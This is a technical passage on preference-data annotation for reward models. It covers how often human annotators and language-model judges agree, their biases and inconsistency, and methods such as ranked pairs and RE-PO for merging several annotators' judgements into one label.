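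The sample was also small, with a margin of error of about five points. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was unusually difficult, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. But they had already removed comparisons in which the annotator expressed the weakest possible preference, which should have raised agreement. The evidence doesn't show how much of the gap, if any, comes from how the two companies selected people.

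### How filtering raised agreement in HelpSteer

For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States through Scale AI. They rated each reply from 0 to 4 on five attributes, and rated the two replies to a prompt one after the other to keep the scores consistent. At least three annotators rated each sample. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, the team recruited two more. Samples averaged 3.41 annotators, which implies that about one in five needed the extra two.

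Agreement was low at first. The team then worked with Scale AI to clarify the guidelines, for example on whether coherence covers earlier turns of the conversation. Scale AI removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and only the three ratings closest to one another counted. The team also dropped the samples in which helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total. In total, Scale AI and the researchers discarded about half of all annotations.

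| Weighted kappa | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| With clearer guidelines and outliers removed | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| With contested samples dropped too | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

The second row combines the effects of clearer guidelines, which can make people agree more, and of removing outliers, which only changes whose ratings count. Suppose three people rate a reply 1, 1 and 4, and the two extra annotators give it 2 and 4. Keeping the closest three ratings, 1, 1 and 2, removes the ratings of both people who considered the reply perfect. Wang and colleagues do not report how much of the increase came from each change.

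Coherence has a low kappa mainly because nearly all the replies were coherent. Ratings averaged 3.64 out of 4 and varied little, so two annotators would often give similar ratings by chance. A rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that two annotators' coherence ratings were typically no further apart than their helpfulness ratings.

HelpSteer3 applied similar filters to graded preferences on a larger scale, with more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. The science subset required a relevant degree, the code subset required software engineering experience, and the multilingual subset required fluency in the language. Weighted kappa was 0.894 for science and 0.897 for code, almost the same as the 0.896 for general prompts, which had lower entry requirements. The multilingual subset had the lowest value, 0.857, but its annotators gave fewer strong preferences.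 By the same kind of rough calculation, their answers were about as close together as those for general prompts.

These values are a poor measure of how well people agreed before filtering. HelpSteer3's annotators chose from six scores: −3, −2 and −1 favoured the first reply, and 1, 2 and 3 favoured the second. The team kept the three scores closest to one another and dropped the sample if they spanned more than two points. A sample with five annotators always passes this test, because at least three must favour the same reply and their scores span at most two points.

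With three annotators, the test can fail, but it also makes random answers look consistent. If three people pick scores at random, 60 of the 216 equally likely combinations span two points or less, and weighted kappa among those 60 is about 0.83.

Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement among NVIDIA's annotators (0.89) partly to filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control. The filters are meant to produce clean training data and may well do so, but the 0.89 figure is not evidence that people judging new replies would agree that closely.

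Weighted kappa for the HelpSteer2 replies was 0.878 for graded preferences after filtering. It was 0.389 when Zhang and colleagues kept all the annotations and took each person's preference to be the difference between their two helpfulness ratings. Some of this gap comes from the change of format. The difference between two ratings contains the errors in both. It also cancels out whatever the two replies have in common, so kappa doesn't rise when annotators agree that both replies to a hard prompt are poor.

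### Easier and harder comparisons

Agreement also depends on the subject. Among the research reports, Fleiss' kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. Experts agreed on roughly 75% of the legal comparisons and 67% of the artistic ones. The researchers attribute this to how verifiable the claims are. A dataset's overall agreement can therefore change with its mix of topics, even if the annotators stay the same.

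Annotators also agree less when the candidate replies are similar, because choices between near-equals are almost random. In both HelpSteer datasets, the two replies to a prompt always came from different sources, which tends to produce clearer differences. Anthropic's pairs often came from a single model.

Large differences don't guarantee agreement, though. In the explanation study, the expert's reply came last in 59% of the rankings, so the freelancers broadly preferred GPT-4, but they disagreed about much of the rest. Those who favoured the plain GPT-4 reply often found the other GPT-4 reply too wordy, although it was only about ten words longer on average. Others liked that reply because it asked the student a thought-provoking question.

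Similar replies can also hide disagreement. In the example of the grieving user from Zhang and colleagues at Meta, religious and secular annotators may agree on the best of four secular replies but would have disagreed about a religious one. Their Community Alignment dataset is better suited to finding such disagreements because its candidate replies are deliberately varied.

### What people disagree about

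*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, studies why annotators disagree by identifying pairs on which people favoured opposite replies. It excludes pairs on which everyone chose a tie or expressed only a slight preference. The remaining pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2, annotators strongly preferred opposite replies.

The researchers read 100 of these pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, and these were the most common ones apart from refusals:

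| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request with more than one sensible reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors or made-up content in a reply | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two replies were 356 and 53 words long. In a HelpSteer2 example, the prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One reply described the database software in the first person, while the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both replies reflect reasonable readings of the request. Refusals caused many more disputes in MultiPref, which includes some prompts written to provoke harmful replies, than in HelpSteer2.

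Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator mistakes. The examples make this plausible, and a team that treats dissent as noise in training would then discard real information about what some users want. But the evidence has gaps, because the "errors" category covers errors in the replies, and the list has no category for an annotator who misread something, got tired or would have chosen differently the next day. The three researchers also inferred the causes from the texts, and they often disagreed about them (kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2).

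The analysis also covers only pairs on which annotators disagreed. Nearly every pair of replies differs in length, including those on which annotators agree, so a difference in length may not have caused the disagreement. A stronger test would be whether the same differences are less common in pairs on which annotators agreed.

Even the 39% is partly a result of having four annotators. If everyone had the same preferences but picked the wrong reply 10% of the time, at least one of four people would dissent on 34% of pairs. This model is too simple to explain all the data, because people with such a low error rate would agree far more closely than MultiPref's annotators did. But the number of contested pairs alone can't show whether people have different preferences.

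### When people disagree with themselves

The most direct way to measure an individual's inconsistency is to ask them the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked ten participants the same questions again after three days. They repeated 51 of 75 choices (68.0%), including 73.9% of strong preferences and 58.6% of slight ones.

This is lower than it may seem, because participants were judging answers to their own questions. It isn't quite comparable with the 50% expected from coin flips, though, because participants could answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change. In the main study, about 18% of judgements were ties, so random answers would have matched roughly 41% of the time. With only 75 repeats, the margin of error is about 11 points either way.

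Repeat judgements help to interpret agreement between people. Suppose there are no ties, and p is the chance that someone picks the first of two replies on any given day. Then

chance of repeating the choice = p² + (1 − p)²

Two people with identical preferences and the same amount of random variation would be expected to agree with each other as often as each repeats their own choices. For example, someone who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time repeats their choice 68% of the time, and would also agree 68% of the time with another person who has the same favourite and picks it 80% of the time.

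A team that knows how often annotators repeat their own choices and how often they agree with each other can separate inconsistency from differences in preference. If annotators repeat their own choices 80% of the time but agree with each other only 70% of the time, they disagree on 30% of pairs. They would still disagree on 20% of pairs if they all had the same preferences, so differences between people account for the other 10 percentage points. If they repeated their own choices only 70% of the time, there would be no sign that their preferences differed.

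None of the agreement figures in the main table comes with a repeat rate, meaning how often annotators made the same choice when they judged the same replies again. A repeat rate from another study is a poor substitute because the tasks differ. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, more often than the participants in the memory study agreed with themselves. But in the memory study, both replies came from the same model, which answered once with personal information about the user and once without it.

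Most projects could add repeat judgements with little extra work. Showing each annotator a few old comparisons again, with the replies in a different order, would be enough for a rough estimate of their consistency. A gap of several days or weeks is better than a few minutes, because people may remember their earlier answers and so look more consistent than they are.

### Agreement at later turns

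None of the figures in the main table is broken down by turn, even though several of the datasets contain long conversations. In HelpSteer3, for example, the conversation before the judged replies averages 3.5 turns. The figures therefore don't show whether people agree less about replies deeper in a thread, which would be useful to know for conversation trees.

Agreement could fall at later turns because annotators have more to read and may skim. They can also disagree about how much the earlier conversation should count, a question NVIDIA had to settle in its guidelines. Agreement could also rise, because a longer thread contains more information about what the user wants. A user whose first question was vague may have clarified it by the third message, which removes one of the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

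The closest available evidence on whether annotators become less consistent as conversations go on is indirect. The accuracy of Anthropic's reward models changed little after the first turn, and it would probably have fallen if annotators had become much less consistent. However, replies may also have become easier or harder to tell apart at later turns, which would affect accuracy too.

A tree with several independent rankings at every level could better show whether agreement changes with depth, as long as the team kept each person's ranking. The fairest comparison would use the same annotators and the same model's replies at each depth. OpenAssistant collected rankings at several depths, but the merged ranks do not show where the volunteers disagreed.

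## Using language models as annotators

Language models can also act as annotators, and much of the public preference data now comes from them rather than from people. They are cheap enough to use on every pair of sibling replies in a large tree, and they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. This agreement doesn't prove that their judgements are good, because a model can also agree with people by sharing their mistakes.

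### Putting siblings in a prompt

To have a model compare two siblings, a developer writes a prompt with the instructions, the shared thread and both replies. For R3 and R4 in the nine-message tree, it might look like this:

```
Instructions: decide which reply is more accurate and helpful.
Conversation so far: Q1, R1, Q2
First reply: R3
Second reply: R4
Give a short reason, then answer "first", "second" or "tie".
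```

A language model can also score each reply separately instead of comparing replies in pairs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares the two methods. Separate scores may miss subtle differences, but they need far fewer requests. Comparing every pair of four sibling replies in both orders takes 12 requests, and nine siblings take 72.

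A language model used as an annotator needs to be given the whole conversation in one prompt. When Zheng and colleagues split two-turn conversations across separate prompts, GPT-4 sometimes misidentified what an assistant had said earlier. In one case, the user asked for a plan based on "your second example". GPT-4 used the second example from the other assistant's list and marked down a reply that had done what the user asked. Putting the complete conversations in one prompt made such errors much less common.

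Models can also copy errors from the replies they judge. On ten maths questions, each judged with the replies in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, including some on problems it could solve by itself. Having GPT-4 solve each problem first and adding its solution to the prompt as a reference cut the failures to three.

### Showing the replies in both orders

A model's verdict can depend on which reply comes first, so the standard precaution is to query it twice, swapping the replies the second time. If the model picks R3 both times, R3 wins. If it picks whichever reply comes first both times, Zheng and colleagues count the result as a tie. Querying once with the replies in random order takes half as many queries and keeps the bias from consistently favouring one source of replies, but individual labels can still be wrong.

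In 2023, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. When one model had written two similar answers, the verdicts matched for only 65% of pairs. When the answers came from models of very different quality, the verdicts matched for 98.8%.

The order of the replies still affects newer models' verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how often swapping the replies changed the verdict for 16 models. The median was 9% on MT-Bench, the two-turn question set from the 2023 study, and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of answers labelled for correctness. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), models had to choose between two summaries without a tie option. Swapping the summaries changed the choice in 24% of cases for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with the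 50% expected from choosing at random.

Position bias also varies by task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly balanced in Norman's test on MT-Bench. But *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons of summaries in which order affected Haiku's verdict. In 794 of them, Haiku picked whichever summary came second both times, and in only one did it pick whichever came first both times. A team therefore has to measure position bias on its own data.

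Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal position bias. When Norman and colleagues repeated their tests, Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts (a reliability of 0.992), yet it favoured one position about 69% of the time. Taking several samples from one model reduces random variation but doesn't remove a consistent bias.

### UltraFeedback and later methods

The best-known early dataset of this kind is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). It has 63,967 instructions, each with four replies from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 was given all four replies together, with a description of what each score meant. It scored each reply from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and had to give reasons. This produced more than a million scores and 340,025 pairs, out of a possible 383,802. The missing 11% were presumably ties. Ties were far more common in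 Bansal and colleagues' human ratings, at 41%, probably because a single score has coarser steps than an average of four.

A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted people's choices 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human-labelled datasets. Adding human comparisons from three of those datasets to the training data raised the average to 71.0%. Accuracy stayed at about 65% on the fourth, which was not used for training. The model thus seems to have learned more from the human comparisons about the tasks and preferences in those three datasets than about quality in general.

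No single dataset has replaced UltraFeedback. Newer projects tend to use several models as judges, add human-judged examples to the judges' prompts, or ask narrow questions about each reply and use a fixed rule to turn the answers into a preference.

### How often models match people

For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues had six models answer 80 two-turn questions and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Two studies from 2026 also measured agreement among people on the same task. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, people and models compared research ideas. In *EUDAIMONIA*, a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, they labelled whether a reply broke a given rule.

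| Task | Person with person | Model with person |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turn, ties dropped | 81% | 85% (GPT-4) |
| MT-Bench, second turn, ties dropped | 82% | 85% (GPT-4) |
| MT-Bench, first turn, ties kept | 63% | 66% (GPT-4) |
| MT-Bench, second turn, ties kept | 67% | 66% (GPT-4) |
| Research ideas, ties kept | 44% | 64% (GPT-5.6 Sol), 65% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Rule violations | 89% | 87% (Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), 81% (GPT-5.4) |

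The 85% agreement on MT-Bench excludes about a third of the votes, including those on pairs where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the replies were swapped. With ties included, GPT-4 no longer agrees with people more often than they agree with each other at the second turn. People agreed with each other at least as often at the second turn as at the first. However, the second-turn replies were not siblings, because each assistant was continuing from its own first answer.

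The gap on research ideas comes largely from ties. Two people preferred opposite ideas in only 10% of comparisons, but one often called a tie when the other chose a winner. The 44% figure is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 30% to 58%.

Norman and colleagues tested 21 models, released up to April 2026, as judges on MT-Bench. The models matched the human votes 79% to 85% of the time. That appears no better than GPT-4 did in 2023, but the newer test was probably stricter because it dropped the comparisons that people had called a tie and kept those that only the model had called a tie.

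The study also reports kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51, and attributes the gap between these and the percentages to chance agreement. Chance can't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78 if the three answers were equally common. The kappas probably include the human ties that the percentages leave out. If the answers are again assumed to be equally common, the highest kappa corresponds to about 67% agreement, almost the same as GPT-4's 66% with ties included.

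Newer models have improved much more at recognizing correct answers:

| Model | Matches human votes (MT-Bench) | Picks the correct answer (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 84.9% | 96.4% |

The most likely explanation is that disagreement among people limits how well any model can match their votes. Other recent results fit this. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol matched human labels on factual answers 90% to 93% of the time. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a study of multi-turn dialogues, agreement between a model and people (kappa) was 0.68 on whether the assistant had completed the task, but 0.53 on the quality of the dialogue.

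### Matching the majority without being right

Suppose 80% of people prefer a confident but wrong answer about US presidential elections to one that admits ignorance. Two people chosen at random will agree 68% of the time. A model that always picks the confident answer will agree with a random person 80% of the time, so it appears to be a better annotator than a human. A careful fact-checker would agree with a random person only 20% of the time.

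The model does well in this example because it always picks the most popular answer, while individual people vary. Comparing it with a majority vote makes its lead over individual people look larger, so the fair test described earlier also compares a held-out person with the combined judgement of the others.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to ratings of software texts. On code summaries that three people had all rated differently, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the median rating was 0.41 to 0.45, while the people's alpha with each other was about zero. The researchers then replaced the model with a held-out person, using summaries on which the other two people disagreed. The held-out person's agreement exceeded the other two's agreement with each other by even more than GPT-4-turbo's did on the same summaries. These gaps arose because the items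 were selected for disagreement among the other raters, which lowers those raters' agreement with each other but not the added rater's agreement with them.

Over complete sets of items, models mostly agreed less with the median than the held-out person did. For ratings of how well a message explained the reason for a code change, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had alphas of 0.60 to 0.64 with the median, against 0.78 for a held-out person. The size of the gap may differ for chat replies, but the same test would work for sibling replies with at least four annotators.

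### When models agree with each other

In the research-idea study, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with each other 82% of the time, much more often than either agreed with people. The models may judge more carefully than people do, or they may have the same habits. Agreement depends partly on which company made the models, which suggests that shared habits play some role. In *ScholarPeer* (2026), a study of automated peer review, two Gemini models agreed with each other on 88% of comparisons, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with them on 77% and 79%.

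Shared errors are easy to miss. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that when a judge model has the wrong answer to a question, it marks other models correct for giving the same answer. This inflated the measured accuracy of models weaker than the judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automatic judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. Using more expensive models didn't fix this. The cause may be similar training, but the human raters may also have followed conventions that nobody had written down for the models.

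Adding judges therefore helps less than it seems to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single model outperformed a panel, because the majority vote diluted its judgement with weaker, largely redundant ones. Under the correction for correlated judgements given earlier, nine judges whose errors have a correlation of about 0.44 are worth only two independent judges.

Models may also favour their own writing, which matters if the judge wrote one of the sibling replies. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank medical conversations that they had generated. The models tended to rank their own conversations higher than other judges did, and this bias did not change consistently between two and eight turns. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of multi-turn dialogue, found an advantage of only 0.4 points for models from the judge's own family, which could easily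 be chance. These results are compatible because a model may favour its own text without favouring text from other models in its family. Using a judge that wrote none of the candidates avoids the bias towards its own text, which is the more clearly demonstrated of the two.

### A test with legal answers

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) tests whether preference data depend on which model labelled them. The researchers took 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, and paired each with six sets of legal passages, three of which contained the answer. Four models wrote replies. GPT-OSS-120B then labelled whether each reply attempted an answer, whether the passages supported it, and whether it was correct and complete compared with an expert's reference answer.

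A fixed rule turned the labels into 1,220 preference pairs. If the passages lacked the answer, the rule ranked declining above answering. If they contained it, the order was reversed, and two attempted answers were compared first on support, then on correctness, then on completeness.

Three other models labelled the same replies, and the researchers rebuilt the pairs from the new labels. The preferred reply stayed the same in 1,119 pairs (91.7%) and switched in 15 (1.2%). The other 86 presumably became ties. The researchers don't specify how they combined the three models' labels.

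Most of these pairs were easy. In 957 of them, one reply answered and the other declined, and 99.8% of those kept their direction. Of the other 263 pairs, about 164 (62%) kept theirs. Agreement between the models was particularly low on whether the passages supported an answer, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.379.

The test is good evidence that another model would produce nearly the same answer-or-decline pairs, but much weaker evidence for the finer distinctions. It doesn't establish that any of the preferences are legally sound, because no legal experts checked the labels. It also doesn't check the rule itself, so four models could apply the rule perfectly and still produce preferences that a lawyer would reject. When the passages contain the answer, the rule ranks even a wrong answer above declining, whereas OpenAssistant's guidelines rank an admission of ignorance above a wrong answer.

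### Dividing the work between people and models

Some projects divide the labelling between people and language models. MultiPref grew out of research on predicting which comparisons most need human judgement, so that a model can label the rest. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses people's judgements to guide the models. The team started with public preference pairs and had people verify a small set of them. They trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on the verified set. For each verified pair, the system then retrieved up to eight similar unverified pairs if the reward model had chosen the wrong reply, and as few as one if it was confidently right. A group of language models labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples.

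After eight rounds, the team had about a million pairs. It then processed tens of millions more without human annotators, using language models to re-judge only the pairs where the reward model disagreed with the existing label. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

Liu and colleagues measured how much human work helped in the first round. Filtering the new pairs with language models raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Adding similar human-verified examples to the language models' prompts added 0.9 points.

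A second experiment suggests that much of the human advantage came from preparation and tools. People who saw only the conversation and the two replies improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points with guidelines that a language model had written for each pair, and 3.2 points with the full procedure, which included search engines and AI assistants. The three groups of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may be noise. The experiment also doesn't show how much the models would have gained from the same tools.

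Human judgement still matters most when the label is supposed to record what people want. People are divided over whether a reply to a grieving user should be religious or secular, and a single verdict from a model hides that division. The person who wrote a request may also know things about its purpose that aren't in the thread. Specialist questions need human experts because several models may label the same false claim as true.

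Models are better suited to comparing sibling replies that clearly differ in quality, and to questions such as whether a reply declined to answer. A team can send people the pairs on which a model's verdict changes with the order of the replies, or on which models from different companies disagree. To find errors that all the models share, people also have to judge a random sample of the pairs on which the models agree, preferably without seeing the models' verdicts, which could influence their own. When Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's reasons for disagreeing with them, the people were willing to change their votes in 34% of cases.

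## Merging several annotators' judgements into one label

When several annotators have judged the same sibling replies, a developer usually needs one label for each pair before training a reward model. OpenAssistant merged its volunteers' rankings with a voting method. Other teams take the majority's choice, average the ratings, remove outlying annotators, or estimate how reliable each annotator is.

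### Ranked pairs

Kilcher and colleagues treated the rankings as ballots in an election among the replies. They merged them with ranked pairs, a method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987:

1. For each pair of replies, count how many annotators prefer each one.
2. Sort the pairs by the size of the majority, largest first.
3. Go down the list and record each majority preference, but skip any that would close a cycle with those already recorded.
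4. Take the reply that no remaining reply beats, add it to the end of the merged ranking, and repeat until no replies are left.

The three annotators in the running example ranked four replies A B C D, B A C D and A C D B. Their votes are:

| Majority preference | Votes |
|---|---|
| A over C | 3–0 |
| A over D | 3–0 |
| C over D | 3–0 |
| A over B | 2–1 |
| B over C | 2–1 |
| B over D | 2–1 |

None of these preferences creates a cycle, so the merged ranking, A > B > C > D, keeps all six. B comes second even though annotator 3 ranked it last. If B contains a factual error that only annotator 3 caught, the reward model will train on two wrong pairs, B over C and B over D.

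### When majorities form a cycle

Suppose seven annotators rank three replies, A, B and C, from best to worst. Three choose the order A, B, C, two choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B. A beats B by 5 votes to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. Every reply loses to another, so the pairwise majorities alone don't give an order.

Ranked pairs records A over B and B over C, then skips C over A because it would close the cycle, so the final ranking is A, B, C. A reward model trained on this ranking will learn that A is better than C, although four of the seven annotators preferred C.

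The order of A and C also depends on whether B is included. If a moderator deletes B as spam, C beats A by 4 to 3, although no annotator has changed their ranking. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that every rule for merging rankings of three or more options has this flaw or a worse one, such as always following the same annotator.

### Two replies or three annotators

OpenAssistant's published settings allowed at most two replies to a message and required three rankings. Two replies form only one pair, so the ranked pairs method gives the same result as a majority vote. Some messages had far more replies, since a copy of the data hosted on Hugging Face has ranks from 0 to 15.

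With three or more replies, majority preferences can form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Three annotators are too few to settle a three-way cycle by vote margin, because every majority in it is 2–1. Each annotator's ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences, so three rankings supply at most six votes for them. Each preference needs at least two votes for a majority, so each gets exactly two.

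If the rankings are A B C, B C A and C A B, ranked pairs can return any of the three, depending on which preference the software considers last. *p-orderings* (2025), a paper on voting methods, notes that ranked pairs always gives a unique order when no two margins are equal. Kilcher and colleagues don't give a rule for equal margins. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) breaks ties with an arbitrary ordering of the candidates. If a team broke ties by the order in which people wrote the replies, older replies would gain a small advantage.

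Adding a few more annotators wouldn't help much. By the same counting, ranked pairs can settle a three-way cycle without a tie-break only if there are at least seven annotators. Cycles are uncommon in small sets. If three people ranked three replies at random, 1 set in 18 would contain a cycle, and annotators who partly agree should produce fewer. But a set of 16 replies contains 560 groups of three, any of which could form a cycle. A team that finds a tied cycle can leave its pairs out of training instead of letting an arbitrary rule choose the best reply.

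### Averages, majorities and outliers

Averaging each reply's rank positions is simpler and also gives A B C D in the running example, but near-duplicate replies can change the winner. If there are only two replies, A and B, and three of five annotators prefer A, then A's average position is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A comes first. Adding a slightly worse copy of B, which everyone ranks just below the original, worsens A's average to 1.8 and leaves B's at 1.6, so B comes first.

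Ranked pairs still puts A first, because three of the five annotators prefer it to either version of B. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) lists this resistance to near-copies among the method's advantages. The resistance is useful when a language model writes the candidates, since several samples may have nearly the same content.

Averaging ranks can also give a more appealing result than ranked pairs. In an example from Electowiki's *Ranked Pairs*, 48% of voters rank A > B > C, 49% rank C > A > B, and 3% rank B > C > A. Ranked pairs puts C first because 52% of voters prefer it to A. Averaging puts A first because 97% of voters rank it first or second.

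Averaging ratings gives strong opinions more weight. If three annotators give one reply 5, 5 and 1, and its sibling 4, 4 and 4, two of the three prefer the first reply but the second has the higher average. This is useful if the third annotator found a dangerous error, but harmful if they misread the reply. Averages are also unfair when different people rate the two siblings, because a strict annotator lowers the score of whichever reply they rate.

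Majority voting works well when annotators make independent mistakes and are usually right. If each one picks the better reply 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. But if an error is so hard to spot that each annotator picks the better reply only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. A majority label also doesn't record how close the vote was. Developers can keep that information by training on vote shares, as the next section explains.

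Some teams remove outlying judgements before merging, as NVIDIA did when it kept only the three closest ratings for HelpSteer2. In the running example, removing annotator 3 leaves A and B tied for first, because annotator 3 cast the deciding vote for A.

The rule for finding outliers also has to suit the size of the panel. In *A significant excess in major merger rate for AGNs* (2020), an astronomy paper, experts ranked images of galaxies, and the researchers discarded any rank more than two standard deviations from that galaxy's average. With fewer than six annotators, this rule cannot remove a rank, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation.

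### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Instead of removing annotators, a team can give their judgements different weights. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 each pick the better reply 60% of the time and annotator 3 does so 90% of the time, with independent errors. The first two prefer B to C, and annotator 3 prefers C to B. If B and C were equally likely to be better beforehand, the probability that C is better is

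(0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1) = 80%

The same calculation puts D above B, so the merged ranking becomes annotator 3's own, A C D B.

In practice, nobody knows these reliabilities in advance. Statisticians have estimated them since the 1970s by alternating between two steps. They infer the likely right answers from the current reliability estimates, then update the estimate for each annotator according to how often that person gave those answers.

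Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, built this procedure into the training of an assistant. Their main experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For each label, let p be the probability, according to the assistant being trained, that the annotator's preferred reply is really better. Let η be the annotator's estimated reliability. The probability that the label is correct is then

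w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

If p is 0.2, a label has a w of 0.69 when the annotator's reliability is 0.9, and 0.27 when it is 0.6. Training gives weight w to the recorded preference and 1 − w to its opposite, so in the second case it pushes the assistant mostly towards the reply that the annotator rejected. The annotator's reliability then moves towards the average w of their labels. The method never merges the annotators' answers into one label.

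Some labels with a low w look like mistakes. In one example, the prompt asked for a topic number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The reply labelled as preferred gave the right number, then invented further questions and answered them. The rejected reply gave the same number with a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% probability that this label was correct.

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on the training portion of MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators. They trained two small assistants with and without RE-PO, then measured how often a language model preferred their answers to reference answers on AlpacaEval 2, a standard test. The length-controlled figures correct for that model's preference for longer answers.

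| Assistant and measure | Plain DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, length-controlled win rate | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Mistral 7B, raw win rate | 26.4% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, length-controlled win rate | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, raw win rate | 39.3% | 44.4% |

The gains were similar with a different language model as the judge, at 2.7 to 4.2 points. Most annotators had estimated reliabilities close to 1, but a smaller group had much lower ones.

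The gains may not have come from knowing who made each judgement. In another experiment, the data had no annotator identifiers, so the researchers treated all the labels as one person's, and RE-PO still raised Mistral's length-controlled win rate from 28.5% to 35.5%. They got that 7.0-point gain when they assumed a starting reliability of 0.9, but the three other starting values they tried gave gains of only 2.4 to 2.9 points. Cao and colleagues also didn't compare RE-PO with training on majority votes or averages, so the MultiPref results don't show that it is a better way to combine annotators' judgements.

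### Whether disagreement is error

RE-PO assumes that every pair has one correct answer, which annotators sometimes get wrong. When the researchers added random errors to a dataset, the estimates of annotators' reliability closely tracked the true values. But differences in taste aren't random errors. An annotator who always prefers short replies, in a group that mostly prefers long ones, could get the same low reliability estimate as someone who clicks carelessly, and so could a careful fact-checker among people who don't check facts.

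Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that picking a single winner discards answers that many people consider valid. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, but Malaysia, which also took in Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, dates from 1963. If annotators split between the two dates, a merged label marks one date as the worse answer.

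Twenty Malaysians judged language models' replies to questions on topics such as religion, language and work. Each question had three replies. Three participants judged each set and could accept as many replies as they liked. On 85 of the 107 questions (79%), at least two replies were acceptable to a majority.

Participants accepted 65% of all replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would have had two or more replies with majority support, so the observed 79% isn't evidence of a hidden consensus. The participants' written reasons are more persuasive. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a reply with pragmatic advice. Two also accepted a reply that weighed moral principle against career obligations, and explained why.

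Chua and colleagues also found that the first of the three replies won on 57 questions, the second on 36 and the third on 14, although participants accepted the second reply most often overall. They interpret this as a distortion caused by picking one winner. But 44 questions had no unique winner, so a tie-break that favoured the first reply could explain much of the pattern.

The study involved no training, so it doesn't show what a reward model would learn from merged labels. A reply ranked second may still get a high score, but if the labels consistently favour one kind of valid answer, the reward model will learn to score the other kind lower.

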